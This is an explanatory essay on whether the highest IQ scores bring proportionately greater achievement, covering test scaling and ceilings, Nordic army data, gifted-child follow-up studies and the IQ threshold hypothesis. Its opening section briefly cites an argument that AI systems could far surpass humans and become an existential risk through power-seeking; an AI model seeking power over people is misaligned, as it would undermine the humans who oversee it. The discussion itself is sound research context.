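# Does extreme intelligence lead to proportionate achievement?

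## What is being asked, and what do intelligence tests measure at the top of the range?

Intelligence tests measure how well people reason, learn and solve problems, and psychologists have used them for more than a century to predict success at school and at work. They predict well by the standards of the field. Lubinski (2025), in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, endorses the view of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that general mental ability is by far the best single predictor of important outcomes. Yet the people with the very highest scores seldom lead large firms or governments, and few become famous. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015) linked the army test results of more than a million Swedish men to their later careers and found that the median chief executive of a large company was well above average in cognitive ability, but only in the top 17%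 of the population.

The question has become part of the debate about artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI systems to surpass people by far more than any person surpasses another. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that cognitive abilities gave humans their power to transform the world, and that those abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. Sceptics reply that each further gain in intelligence may bring less than the one before. The lives of very intelligent people are one of the few sources of evidence on this.

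### General intelligence and the IQ scale

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series or pattern puzzles. Psychologists express this tendency as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the Danish army's test and the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test for adults.

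General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind the positive correlations among different mental tests. An IQ score is only an estimate of g, as Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, and some tests estimate it better than others. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objected to giving g special standing in a debate published by Cato Unbound (2007). He argued that any set of related tests must have some largest common dimension, so finding one proves little, and that the same scores could be described along infinitely many other sets of dimensions. His objection bears on what g is, but it does much less to weaken the claim that matters here, which is that scores predict how people's lives go.

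At the top of the range, though, a single number hides differences between mathematical and verbal ability. Lubinski and Benbow's *Intellectual Precocity* describes adolescents in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical reasoning. Some have even more impressive verbal scores, while others barely reach the top 1% in verbal ability.

Test makers calculate an IQ by comparing a person's result with those of a sample of people the same age, then converting the person's rank into a position on the normal curve, or bell curve. By convention, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is usually 15 points. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the mean. A percentile expresses the same rank as the percentage of people who score lower, so someone at the 98th percentile scores higher than 98% of people. Scores become rarer very quickly with distance from the mean.

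| Distance above the mean | IQ | Share of people above | About one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 2.3% | 44 |
| +3 SD | 145 | 0.135% | 740 |
| +4 SD | 160 | 0.003% | 31,600 |

These figures come from the formula for the curve, not from counting people. A sample of 2,000 test-takers would contain, on average, fewer than three people above 145 and most likely nobody above 160, so scores in that region rest heavily on extrapolation. Estimates there are also sensitive to small differences in assumptions. Keating (1975), in *Possible Sampling Bias in Genetic Studies of Genius*, asked how many children with an IQ of 140 or more the psychologist Lewis Terman should have found in the 1920s among some 168,000 schoolchildren. With an SD of 16 points, 140 lies 2.5 SD above the mean and 0.62% of children exceed it, which gives about 1,042 children. With an SD of 13.5, which one could infer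 from the records of the test Terman used, the expected number is 267. Terman's group numbered about 640, so depending on the SD, he either missed nearly four in ten of the eligible children or found more than twice as many as expected.

### Why "twice as intelligent" has no meaning yet

Someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. Haier contrasts IQ with inches and litres, for which zero means none and 100 units are twice 50. James Flynn, best known for documenting the rise of test scores across generations, similarly writes in *Measuring Two Different Things* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that a ruler has a zero point, whereas IQs rank people against one another.

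The percentage difference between two IQ scores depends on the scale. If a test maker reported the same results with a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, the person at IQ 100 would have 500 and the person at IQ 130 would have 700. The second would then be 40% ahead instead of 30%, although neither of them had changed.

Even differences between scores are hard to interpret. Haier warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* makes the stricter claim that the scores are at best ordinal. If so, they rank people without measuring how far apart they are, like finishing places in a race.

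Unlike intelligence scores, many outcomes have a zero and a unit, so it is clear what it means to earn twice as much or hold twice as many patents. Learning speed can be compared in almost the same way. Lubinski reports that 12-year-olds who do as well on a college entrance test as the average college-bound school leaver can learn a full high school course in three weeks, and that the highest scorers can learn twice as much in that time. There is no obvious justification for inferring from the amount of material learned that the faster children have twice the intelligence.

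Asking whether achievement is proportionate to intelligence requires choosing an outcome and a way to measure it, and the choice can change the answer. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, plotted the earnings of Finnish men against their army test results, first as percentiles of earnings and then in euros. Earnings rise more steeply among the highest scorers, which is easier to see in euros because percentiles turn the large gaps in pay between the rich and the very rich into equal steps.

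No true ratio scale for intelligence itself exists yet. Haier hopes researchers will eventually find one, perhaps based on how many milliseconds people take to process information.

### Ceilings, and how to get above them

An ordinary test also runs out of hard questions. Once a person answers nearly everything correctly, the test cannot measure any further ability, a limit psychologists call its ceiling. Measurement error is also often larger for high scores, as Haier notes, so two people who score near the maximum may differ a lot in ability or hardly at all.

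The remedy is to test people early, with questions meant for someone older. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed gifted children for decades, gave children of 13 and under the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. Most of the questions are hard for a child that age, so few reach the maximum score. On the version of the SAT then in use, 500 points in mathematics marked the top 1 in 200 of the age group and 700 points the top 1 in 10,000. A test for 12-year-olds might have given both groups full marks. A few of the children reached the SAT's ceiling before they were 13, and Lubinski and Benbow add that essentially all of the children in these groups would have reached it if they had waited until 17 or 18 to take the test.

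From such testing, Lubinski and Benbow conclude that the top 1% of people span more than a third of the whole range of ability. The tail of a normal curve is long and thin, so the few people above the cutoff, about IQ 135, are spread over a wide range of scores. The claim assumes that a one-point difference at the top represents the same difference in ability as one in the middle, but strictly, IQ scores can't be read that way. Evidence that the differences matter therefore has to come from what the children later did.

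Ceilings affect measures of achievement too. Lubinski recounts a 1928 study in which Hollingworth and Cobb followed two groups of children from age 8 to age 11, one with IQs around 145 and the other around 165. The higher-IQ group learned more, but the achievement tests were too easy to show everything they knew, so the measured gap was smaller than the real one.

### What the Nordic armies record

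Much of the best evidence on ability and careers comes from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, whose armies have tested large shares of each generation of young men. All four armies convert the results to a coarse scale of nine categories, called a "standard nine" or stanine. Wahlkrantz and Melin give the intended share of test-takers in each category, from bottom to top: 4%, 7%, 12%, 17%, 20%, 17%, 12%, 7% and 4%.

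In Norway, category 5 is centred on an IQ of 100 and each step is 7.5 points, or half an SD (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025, *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*). The top category includes everyone above the 96th percentile. In Sweden, it starts at an IQ of about 126, according to *Psychosocial Functioning and Intelligence Both Partly Explain Socioeconomic Inequalities in Premature Death*.

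A stanine does not distinguish a man with an IQ of 127 from one with an IQ of 160. If scores follow the normal curve, half of the men in category 9 are below about 131, only one in 30 is above 145, and about one in 1,300 is above 160. An average for the category therefore reflects fairly bright men far more than extraordinary ones. Researchers often cannot separate the two groups because some armies release only the category. Nordmo and colleagues, for instance, never had the underlying scores.

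The share of men in each category can also change over time. Terviö found that the Finnish army kept the same boundaries for years while results rose, so the top categories came to hold more men than they should have. The average stanine reached 5.87 before the army redrew the boundaries in 1996 and brought it down to 5.17. An army test is also only a stand-in for a full IQ test. The Norwegian test correlates at 0.72 with the Wechsler scale, so if the relation is linear, men who score 2 SD above the mean on the army's test will average about 1.4 SD above it on the Wechsler, an IQ of roughly 122. Wahlkrantz and Melin also report that the pattern puzzles in the Norwegian test measure imprecisely at the upper end, with a possible ceiling, so reporting scores more finely would solve only part of the problem.

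### Three shapes the relation could take

Economists use the term "returns to ability" for how much an outcome, such as salary, rises when ability rises by a given amount, other things being equal. With steady gains, every additional 15 IQ points adds the same amount to salary, say €10,000 a year, whether a person starts from 100 or from 145. With shrinking gains, each additional 15 points still adds something, but less than the previous 15 did. According to the threshold hypothesis, more intelligence adds little or nothing to creativity or achievement above some level, often put at IQ 120.

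Writers often confuse the last two, which have very different implications. Gains can keep shrinking without the total approaching a limit. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper about machines that improve themselves, describes a case where each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first adds 1 unit, the next ones add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never passes 2. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) responds with a different series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, in which the additions also shrink but the total grows without end. This growth is slow, taking 83 terms to pass 5 and more than 12,000 to pass 10. After four terms the two totals are 1.88 and 2.08. With only those four steps to go on, and some measurement error, it would be hard to tell which series they came from. Human scores present a similar difficulty because they span only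 a handful of SDs.

The lack of a natural unit also makes diminishing returns hard to identify. If IQ points near the top represent smaller differences in ability than points in the middle, then gains that look as if they are shrinking per point may be steady per unit of ability. The threshold hypothesis is the only one of the three claims that researchers can test without settling how far apart the points really are, because rescaling IQ cannot turn a flat relationship with achievement into a rising one. However, a test that cannot distinguish 130 from 160, or an achievement measure that tops out early, will produce a flat line whether or not achievement keeps rising with ability.

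### Two questions that sound like one

Researchers can ask how much people with very high scores on ability tests achieve in their careers, or how high the most successful people scored. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, observe that earlier studies had shown that success rises with ability but had not examined how ability varies with success. Terviö calculates both average earnings at each level of ability and average ability at each level of earnings for the same Finnish men.

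The answers can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct. Imagine a town of 10,000 adults with ten leading positions, two held by people among the 100 most intelligent residents and eight by people among the other 9,900. Intelligence seems to matter a great deal if we compare residents' chances of holding a position, because a member of the top 100 is about 25 times as likely as anyone else to hold one, although 98 of the 100 do not. It seems to matter little if we look only at who holds the positions, because eight of the ten leaders come from outside the top 1%.

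Much of the confusion comes from neglecting the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole population. Lubinski and Benbow put the base rate of earning a doctorate in the United States at under 2%. If 20% of a group of gifted children went on to earn one, it would be true both that most of them did not and that they did so at more than ten times the base rate.

The other common mistake is to overlook range restriction. A correlation weakens when researchers study only people within a narrow range of ability, such as those a university or employer has already selected. Keating's calculations for the normal curve put the SD among people above IQ 140 at under 5 points, compared with 16 in the whole population. Suppose ability and some measure of achievement correlate at 0.5 across everyone. Among people above 140, the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.17, even though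 ability contributes just as much to achievement. Finding almost no link between IQ and success among eminent physicists therefore reveals little about whether IQ helped them become eminent physicists.

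## What became of the children with the highest scores?

Several research teams have followed children with very high test scores into middle age. Lewis Terman started the best-known of these studies at Stanford University in 1921 to learn what sort of adult the typical gifted child becomes. Many Americans at the time still expected clever children to burn out, and Terman and Oden recall the slogan "Early ripe, early rot" in *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (1947).

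### How Terman found 1,528 gifted children

The search covered mainly the larger and medium-sized cities of California. Teachers of grades three to eight named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child, and the brightest from the year before. Terman's assistants gave these children a group test. Those who did well went on to a shortened Stanford-Binet, the individual IQ test that Terman had adapted from a French original, and then to the full version. The cutoff was an IQ of 140, although some 60 children between 135 and 139 got in, mostly siblings of other members or older children for whom the test had too few hard questions. Being the youngest in the class was a slightly better sign of a high IQ than being named the brightest by the teacher.

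This search found 661 children. Terman added 365 whom he and volunteer testers had found less systematically, 444, mostly high school students, who qualified on group tests, and 58 siblings who passed a test in 1927–28. Of the 1,070 children who qualified on the Stanford-Binet, more than half scored below 150.

The team tested every pupil in three schools to see how many children the teachers had overlooked. Terman and Oden concluded that the method found close to 90% of those who would have qualified. Three schools are a small sample for that estimate, and Keating's calculations are consistent with a much lower figure. Terman and Oden concede that the children who were missed may have done less well in class or spoken up less. If so, the study favoured children whose ability adults had already noticed.

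It also favoured children from comfortable homes. About 31% of the fathers in the main group worked in the professions and only 7% in semiskilled or unskilled jobs. The average parent had four or five more years of schooling than other adults of the same generation, and the average home had 328 books. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) describes the group as overwhelmingly white, urban and middle class.

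### Good careers and few famous names

Two-thirds of Terman's group earned a bachelor's degree, ten times the national rate for their generation, according to Stanford Magazine. The group included 97 PhDs, 57 medical doctors and 92 lawyers. In 1954 the men in white-collar jobs had a median salary of $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally. A few became well known, including the physiologist Ancel Keys, the film director Edward Dmytryk and Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. None won a Nobel or Pulitzer Prize, according to Albert Hastorf, the psychologist who later ran the study.

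Achievement also depends heavily on circumstances, as the women's careers show. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that 27% of Terman's men earned doctorates but only 4% of the women. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which recruited gifted children in the 1970s, 28% of the men and 24% of the women did. Both studies selected roughly the top 1% in ability. The women's rate rose sixfold in half a century while the men's hardly changed, most likely because universities and employers had opened to women.

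Terman also compared the 150 men he considered most successful with the 150 he considered least successful. The two groups had similar childhood IQs on average, and the successful men stood out more for persistence, confidence and family background. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* concludes that intelligence did not determine who succeeded. That fairly describes these 300 men, but they had all passed a test that excludes about 99% of people, and such a narrow range of scores was bound to weaken any link between IQ and success. The comparison cannot show how the same men would have done with average scores.

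A very high score does not guarantee achievement. Terman and Oden describe one man who lost his father soon after starting high school, left college in his first year for lack of money, and worked as a bus boy and fry cook. In 1940 he scored far above the average for Stanford seniors on a difficult verbal test.

Terman kept helping the people he was studying and may have contributed to some of the success he recorded. He wrote letters of recommendation, helped several get into Stanford and other universities, and persuaded the juvenile authorities to send the 14-year-old Dmytryk to a foster home instead of back to a violent father. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women later said belonging to the study had changed their lives.

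### Why Terman missed two Nobel laureates

Two of the children whom Terman's team tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won Nobel Prizes in Physics. Since the early 1990s, critics have cited this as evidence of a flaw in Terman's method or in IQ tests. But *Genius Revisited Revisited*, an essay on studies of gifted children, puts Shockley's score only about 11 points below the cutoff. That would be an IQ of roughly 129, still within the top 4% or so.

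In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) simulated Terman's search to estimate how likely he was to select either man. Their model had 168,000 candidates and accounted for the reliability of the IQ scores and the relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. They found that Terman was unlikely to select a future laureate, mostly because laureates are so rare and the IQ cutoff was so high. The changes needed to select one or both men were impractical.

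A rough calculation shows how the prize's rarity produces this result. Two laureates among 168,000 children is one in 84,000. If children above Terman's cutoff were 50 times as likely as the average child to win the prize, each would have a one in 1,680 chance. A group of 661 would then contain 0.4 laureates on average, and about two times in three it would contain none. Even this calculation uses a high base rate, because two laureates is unusually many for a pool of that size. *Genius Revisited Revisited* estimates that the United States has about one science laureate per million people. At that rate, a group of 661 with the same fiftyfold advantage would contain no laureate about 97 times in 100.

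The absence of laureates is therefore compatible with IQ mattering a great deal or only moderately. It is evidence against using a single childhood test to screen for future eminence. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence would require measuring a variety of abilities and personal qualities.

### The pupils of Hunter College Elementary School

Hunter College Elementary School in New York City provides a similar case with higher scores. It has admitted children largely on IQ tests since the 1940s, usually at preschool or kindergarten age. *Genius Revisited* (Subotnik, Kassan, Summers and Wasser, 1993) followed up the school's pupils from the years 1948 to 1960. Of the about 600 children who attended in that time, 210 returned questionnaires in 1988, when they were roughly in their forties. Their average childhood IQ was 157.

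More than 80% of the former pupils had at least a master's degree. Among the men, 68% held a PhD or a degree in law or medicine, and the median income was $75,000. The researchers were nonetheless disappointed. According to the foreword, they had found "no creative rebels to shake society out of its complacency". They wondered whether the school had made its pupils less ambitious, or whether a high IQ is necessary but not sufficient for greatness.

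*Genius Revisited Revisited* argues that the absence of science laureates among 600 Hunter pupils needs no special explanation. If the national rate is one laureate per million people, the pupils would have to be more than 1,600 times as likely as average to become laureates before we should expect one among them. Even then, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none.

The essay also points out that scores at four or five correlate only moderately with adult scores, and that a group chosen for extreme results on one test will usually be less extreme on the next. It estimates that pupils who averaged 157 in kindergarten averaged around 133 as adults, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. On the normal curve, about one person in 14,000 scores above 157 and one in 70 above 133. If the estimate is right, many of these pupils became very bright but not extraordinary adults, and careers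 in medicine, law and university teaching are roughly what one would expect.

The record of Hunter College High School provides some support for this. The school selects pupils in adolescence, when scores are better predictors. According to the essay, at least 95 people with Wikipedia entries are linked to the high school and only a handful to the elementary school. The comparison is crude because it ignores the schools' sizes, and a school that selects older children can also choose those who have already proved themselves.

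### The top 1 in 10,000

We can learn little from either group about people at the very top. The Hunter pupils were tested too young, and relatively few of Terman's were "in the profoundly gifted range", as Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) point out. Two later American programmes, which gave the SAT to children of about 12, provide better evidence. SMPY followed 320 people and Duke University's Talent Identification Program followed 259, all of whom had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning before they turned 13. Either score put a child in the top 1 in 10,000 for that age, and nearly all had an estimated IQ of 160 or more.

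The SMPY outcomes below are from when participants were about 38. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reports what the Duke group had done by age 40. Lubinski and Benbow report both sets of results, along with base rates for several of the outcomes.

| Outcome | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral degree | 44% | 37% | under 2% |
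| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | about 1% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% | under 1% in science and technology; under 1% in literary fields |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | not given |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 22.5% | 16.3% | not given |

Members of the two groups were at least 18 times as likely as other Americans to hold a doctorate, and 9 to 15 times as likely to hold a patent. One person in the Duke group held 43 patents, and another had argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court. The SMPY group included a presidential adviser and the founder of three companies.

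Most of them did nothing so unusual. More than half had no doctorate, and at least 85% had no patent. If their achievement had ranked as high as their ability, each of them would have been among the roughly 25,000 most accomplished adults in the United States. About one American in 50 has a doctorate, so earning one falls far short of that level.

A more favorable result comes from Lubinski and colleagues, who compared 380 members of SMPY's ablest group, surveyed at an average age of about 34, with 586 people who had been graduate students at leading American departments of science, mathematics and engineering. Tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities were about equally common in both groups. More of the former graduate students held patents, 26.6% against 14.5%, but nearly everyone earning $250,000 or more came from the gifted group. Overall, the gifted group did about as well, although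 they had been chosen by a single exam at 12, while the graduate students were slightly older, had already chosen science and had won places at leading departments.

In this survey, just over half of the gifted group had a doctorate, compared with 44% in the table, although the people surveyed were younger. The difference probably comes from whom the researchers counted and how they collected the information, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

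Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) looked for rarer success and judged that 12% of 677 gifted adolescents had become eminent by age 50. They counted people in influential positions, such as full professors at research-intensive universities, executives of Fortune 500 companies, and distinguished judges. Few of these people would be widely known. Some of the Hunter professors might have qualified as eminent by this standard, even though *Genius Revisited* expressed the hope for people who would revolutionise a field. Part of the disagreement over whether gifted children fulfil their promise is about how much achievement should count.

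### How much of this success comes from ability?

The gaps between these groups and the general population are too large to be due to sampling error. It is harder to tell how much of the gaps is due to ability, because the children differed from others in more than their scores.

The talent searches could identify only children who entered them. Lubinski and colleagues describe a system in which pupils who score in the top 3% on school achievement tests are invited to take a college entrance exam, and more than 200,000 a year accept. Families who accept probably care more about education than those who decline, and able children with poor marks are never invited. About 30% of the SMPY group had at least one parent born abroad, compared with 41% of its most successful members. If the difference is not due to chance, something about these families may have helped their children succeed, even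 when compared with children of similar ability.

The general population is also an imperfect comparison for groups that were mostly male. In the same survey, 17.8% of the gifted men and 4.3% of the gifted women held patents. Since men in general hold more patents than women, the advantage would look smaller against a base rate for men alone.

High scorers also had different schooling, since they were invited to fast-paced summer courses. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough special schooling of this kind makes an exceptional career more likely. If they are right, some of the success in the table is due to the teaching. Duke's results show that the SMPY figures were not a fluke, but Duke recruited children in much the same way, so these problems remain.

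The remedy is a control group of similar children with ordinary scores. Terman compared his children with ordinary pupils on school and character tests but had no such group to follow into adulthood. Joan Freeman, a British psychologist, followed comparison children into adulthood. She matched each child whom adults had labelled gifted with two classmates of the same age, sex and social background. One was equally able but had no label, and the other was chosen at random. Her study included 210 children.

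Freeman found that gifted people who had excelled at school had not reliably achieved outstanding success by their mid-forties. Overall, though, the more intelligent people were likely to be more successful than others from similar social backgrounds. Freeman also found more emotional problems among children labelled gifted than among equally able children without the label. High ability alone cannot explain that difference. Being labelled may have harmed the children, or parents and teachers may have been quicker to label children who were already struggling.

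A study of 210 children provides very little evidence about people at the one-in-10,000 level. The Nordic army records avoid self-selection, but they group together roughly the top 4%. No study so far has combined an unselected population, precise measurement of the highest scores and a good comparison group. It seems safe to say that very high scores identify people with much better prospects than average and that some of the advantage comes from ability, but the SMPY and Duke figures can't show how much.

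### Young stars and adult stars

Recent research on top performers appears to go further, suggesting that early promise is a poor guide to the highest achievement. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 leading adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. They drew two conclusions that are easily confused: that young stars and adult stars are largely different people, and that the very best adults did worse when young than the adults who ranked just below them.

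The first depends on how one measures overlap. The researchers divide the number of people who were stars at both ages by the number who were stars at either. In sport, about 18% of junior internationals go on to compete internationally as seniors, and about 28% of senior internationals had competed internationally as juniors. Of 1,000 junior internationals, 180 would therefore do so again as seniors, making up 28% of about 640 senior internationals. The two groups would contain about 1,460 people, counting those 180 once. About 12% of them would be stars at both ages, so nearly 90% would be stars at only one.

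The overlap is similarly small between chess players ranked in the world's top ten before age 14 and those ranked there as adults, and between top pupils at secondary school and top students at university. The most relevant comparison shows even less overlap. Children in the top 1% of cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% of earnings are 99% different people. But the second group is five times the size of the first, so the figure would still be 80% if every child in the top 1% grew up to be a top earner.

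Güllich and colleagues calculate that the odds of reaching senior international level are 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other athletes. Most senior internationals still come from the second group because it is so much larger. The researchers acknowledge that this is compatible with early ability being a good predictor.

The second, more surprising conclusion is that the best adults tended to make slower early progress than those just below them. The 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. World-class athletes progressed more slowly in their teens than national-class athletes. Chess players who had ranked in the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher, on average, than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points behind them at 14. The best athletes had also tended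 to try other sports when young, and the best scientists to work in other fields. The researchers suggest that early specialisation may hold people back in the long run.

A selection effect known as Berkson's paradox could produce the same pattern. If half of 400 scientists had an impressive early record and half later made a great discovery, with no connection between the two, 100 would have both, 100 only the early record and 100 only the discovery. If a committee nominated these 300 and gave the prize to everyone with a discovery, half of the 200 winners would have an impressive early record, compared with all 100 of the losing nominees. The winners would look like slower starters, even though an early record had no effect on the chance of making a discovery.

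Güllich and colleagues consider whether their findings could be artefacts of range restriction or of the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time. They argue that neither fits the negative relation between early and adult performance. This is a good answer to those two explanations, since both would normally weaken a positive relation without reversing it. But Berkson's paradox can reverse a positive relation, so their argument does not rule it out.

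The paradox applies only if early performance helped people enter the comparison by some route other than their adult level. That is plausible for Nobel nominees, whose early reputation may bring them to the attention of nominators. It could also happen in sport, if promising teenagers attract the coaching and funding that keep them competing. The explanation fits chess less well, because the adult top ten depends only on current ratings, but that comparison involves just 24 players.

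None of these datasets on slow starters measures intelligence. A scientist's early citations or a chess player's rating at 14 reflects training and opportunity as well as ability, so a laureate with a slow start could have had a very high IQ. According to Güllich and colleagues, many future champions were already ahead of most of their peers when young, and looked slow only in comparison with people who went on to nearly reach the top.

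## Is there a level above which more intelligence makes no difference?

Gifted children do far better than average as adults. This may be because each further step in ability helped them, or because they all had enough ability, with drive and luck explaining the differences among them. The second explanation is called the threshold hypothesis. The usual threshold is an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds.

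The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, describes the idea as well known, well loved and apparently false. Whether he is right depends on which of three claims the name refers to, since evidence against one may not count against the others. The most popular claim is that a fairly high IQ is enough for success in life generally, and that extra points add nothing. The other two are about scores on creativity tests and about creative achievement, such as inventions and publications.

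### From Guilford to Gladwell

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford studied divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) traces the hypothesis to Guilford's remark that a high IQ is almost necessary for doing well on such tests, but not sufficient. On a graph with IQ along the bottom and creativity up the side, people would then fill a triangle, because those with low IQs would all have low creativity, while those with high IQs would range from low to high.

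Later researchers changed this into the claim that creativity rises with IQ up to some point and is unrelated to it above that point. A triangular graph does not imply such a break, since average creativity can rise steadily across the whole range of IQ. In 1973 Guilford and his colleague Christensen reported on 45 tests of divergent thinking. Most of their graphs were triangular, including 20 of the 25 for tasks that involved the meanings of words. None had a break, and they concluded that there was no threshold.

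Other work from the early 1960s had already made the idea of a threshold attractive. Jacob Getzels and Philip Jackson compared private school pupils who did very well on creativity tests with classmates who had higher IQs. The two groups did equally well in their schoolwork. Donald MacKinnon found almost no relation between intelligence scores and creativity among architects, and Frank Barron concluded that intelligence hardly matters for creativity above an IQ of about 120. But the average IQ at the school was around 130, and architects have passed years of examinations. Both studies therefore covered a narrow range of very able people, which would have weakened any link with IQ.

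Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008) spread the broadest version of this idea. Gladwell compares intelligence to height in basketball, where a player has to be tall enough but the tallest player isn't necessarily the best, and argues that IQ points beyond about 120 bring no measurable advantage in the real world. NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011) explains that if this were true, and many applicants were good enough and separated only by luck, an employer who chose the highest scorers would punish the unlucky without benefiting the firm.

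### Why splitting a sample at 120 misleads

The oldest way to test for a threshold is to split people at an IQ of 120 and calculate the correlation between IQ and creativity in each group. A weaker correlation in the upper group counts as evidence of a threshold, but this method tends to produce that result even when there is no threshold.

Suppose IQ and creativity scores correlate at 0.3 and the relation is linear. IQ scores vary less among people above 120, with an SD of about 6 points, compared with nearly 13 for everyone else. The standard formula for range restriction then gives a correlation of 0.26 below the cut and 0.13 above it, although each extra IQ point predicts the same gain in creativity on both sides. The upper group is also small, and with 50 people in it, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Researchers would most likely report a clear relation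 below 120 and none above.

Weiss and colleagues also point out that scores near a test's ceiling are less reliable, which further weakens the correlation in the upper group. They add that measurement error puts some people near the cutoff on the wrong side of it, and that because there is no theoretical reason to put the cutoff at 120, researchers can try several and report the one that shows a threshold.

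### Letting the data choose the break

Segmented regression avoids the arbitrary cut. It fits two straight lines that meet at a point, and a computer searches for the meeting point at which the slope changes most:

predicted creativity = a + b × IQ + c × (IQ − T)

The last term applies only to people above the break, T. The slope is b below the break and b + c above it. If more intelligence made no difference above T, b + c would be zero. Researchers have often accepted a weaker result, in which the line is only flatter above the break than below it, but that would show only that the gains shrink.

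Jauk and colleagues (2013) used this method on 297 adults. Participants listed unusual uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer, and answered questions such as "What can make noise?" Four students rated the originality of the answers. The IQ at which the break appeared varied with how the answers were scored, from well below average to the traditional 120.

Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin show in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* (2019) how such a result can arise by accident. In one example, they gave 400 simulated people unrelated IQ and creativity scores. They then multiplied both of each person's scores by a number between 0 and 1, standing for illness, lack of interest or difficulty with the language. For most people the number was close to 1, but a few lost a large part of both scores. Segmented regression then showed a significant break at an IQ of 120, with a correlation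 of 0.32 below it and −0.09 above.

The simulated people who were ill or bored caused the false thresholds. Those with low ability scored poorly on both measures, which created a correlation at the bottom of the range. Those with high ability landed in the crowded middle of the graph, so they barely affected the top. When no one in the simulation was ill or bored, false thresholds appeared less than 5% of the time.

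Sorjonen and colleagues suspect that this happened in the 2013 study, because a few of its participants had measured IQs of around 60, which is surprising among people who had answered a newspaper notice or a university mailing list. They acknowledge that they cannot prove it, but their example shows that a statistically significant break is weak evidence of a real one.

A third method, necessary condition analysis, returns to Guilford's original idea. It draws a line along the top of the points in a scatterplot and measures the empty space above it in the upper left corner, where people with low intelligence and high creativity would appear. Karwowski and colleagues (2016, 2017) found the empty space they expected and concluded that high creativity requires some minimum level of intelligence.

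The corner for low IQ and high creativity can be empty by chance. If IQ and creativity were unrelated, a sample of 300 would contain, on average, less than one person in both the bottom 5% for IQ and the top 5% for creativity. Weiss and colleagues object that the method does not account for sampling error and that a few unusual people can change the result. Even if high creativity is rare below some minimum IQ, that does not show whether more intelligence helps above it.

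### Breaks that will not stay in one place

Weiss and colleagues review nine earlier tests, of which five reported a threshold and four did not. Two of the four included extra gifted pupils, so they had more people than usual in the range where the threshold is supposed to be.

The level at which the break appears has also varied since then. Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested Chinese children, and Repeykova and colleagues (2025) compared Russian students with students from the United Arab Emirates. The largest recent test, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026), used 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 from an enrichment programme in Hong Kong.

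| Study | People tested | IQ at which the line bends |
|---|---|---|
| Jauk and colleagues, 2013 | 297 adults | 85 for the number of ideas; 100 or 120 when originality counts |
| Shi and colleagues, 2017 | 568 children | 109 for the number of ideas; 117 for originality |
| Weiss and colleagues, 2020 | 456 young people; 438 adults | no bend |
| Repeykova and colleagues, 2025 | Russian and Emirati students | 128 in Russia; 100 in the Emirates |
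| Hong Kong study, 2026 | 9,358 students | no bend at 120; possible bend at 102 |

Cultural differences might explain some of this, as several of the researchers suggest. But the estimates are very imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Emirati break runs from an IQ of 76 to 124, which covers most of the population.

Weiss and colleagues found no significant bend by any of their methods in the two samples they analysed themselves, and they recommend abandoning the hypothesis altogether. But only 47 people in the first sample and 43 in the second were above the traditional threshold, so they could easily have missed a moderate flattening there.

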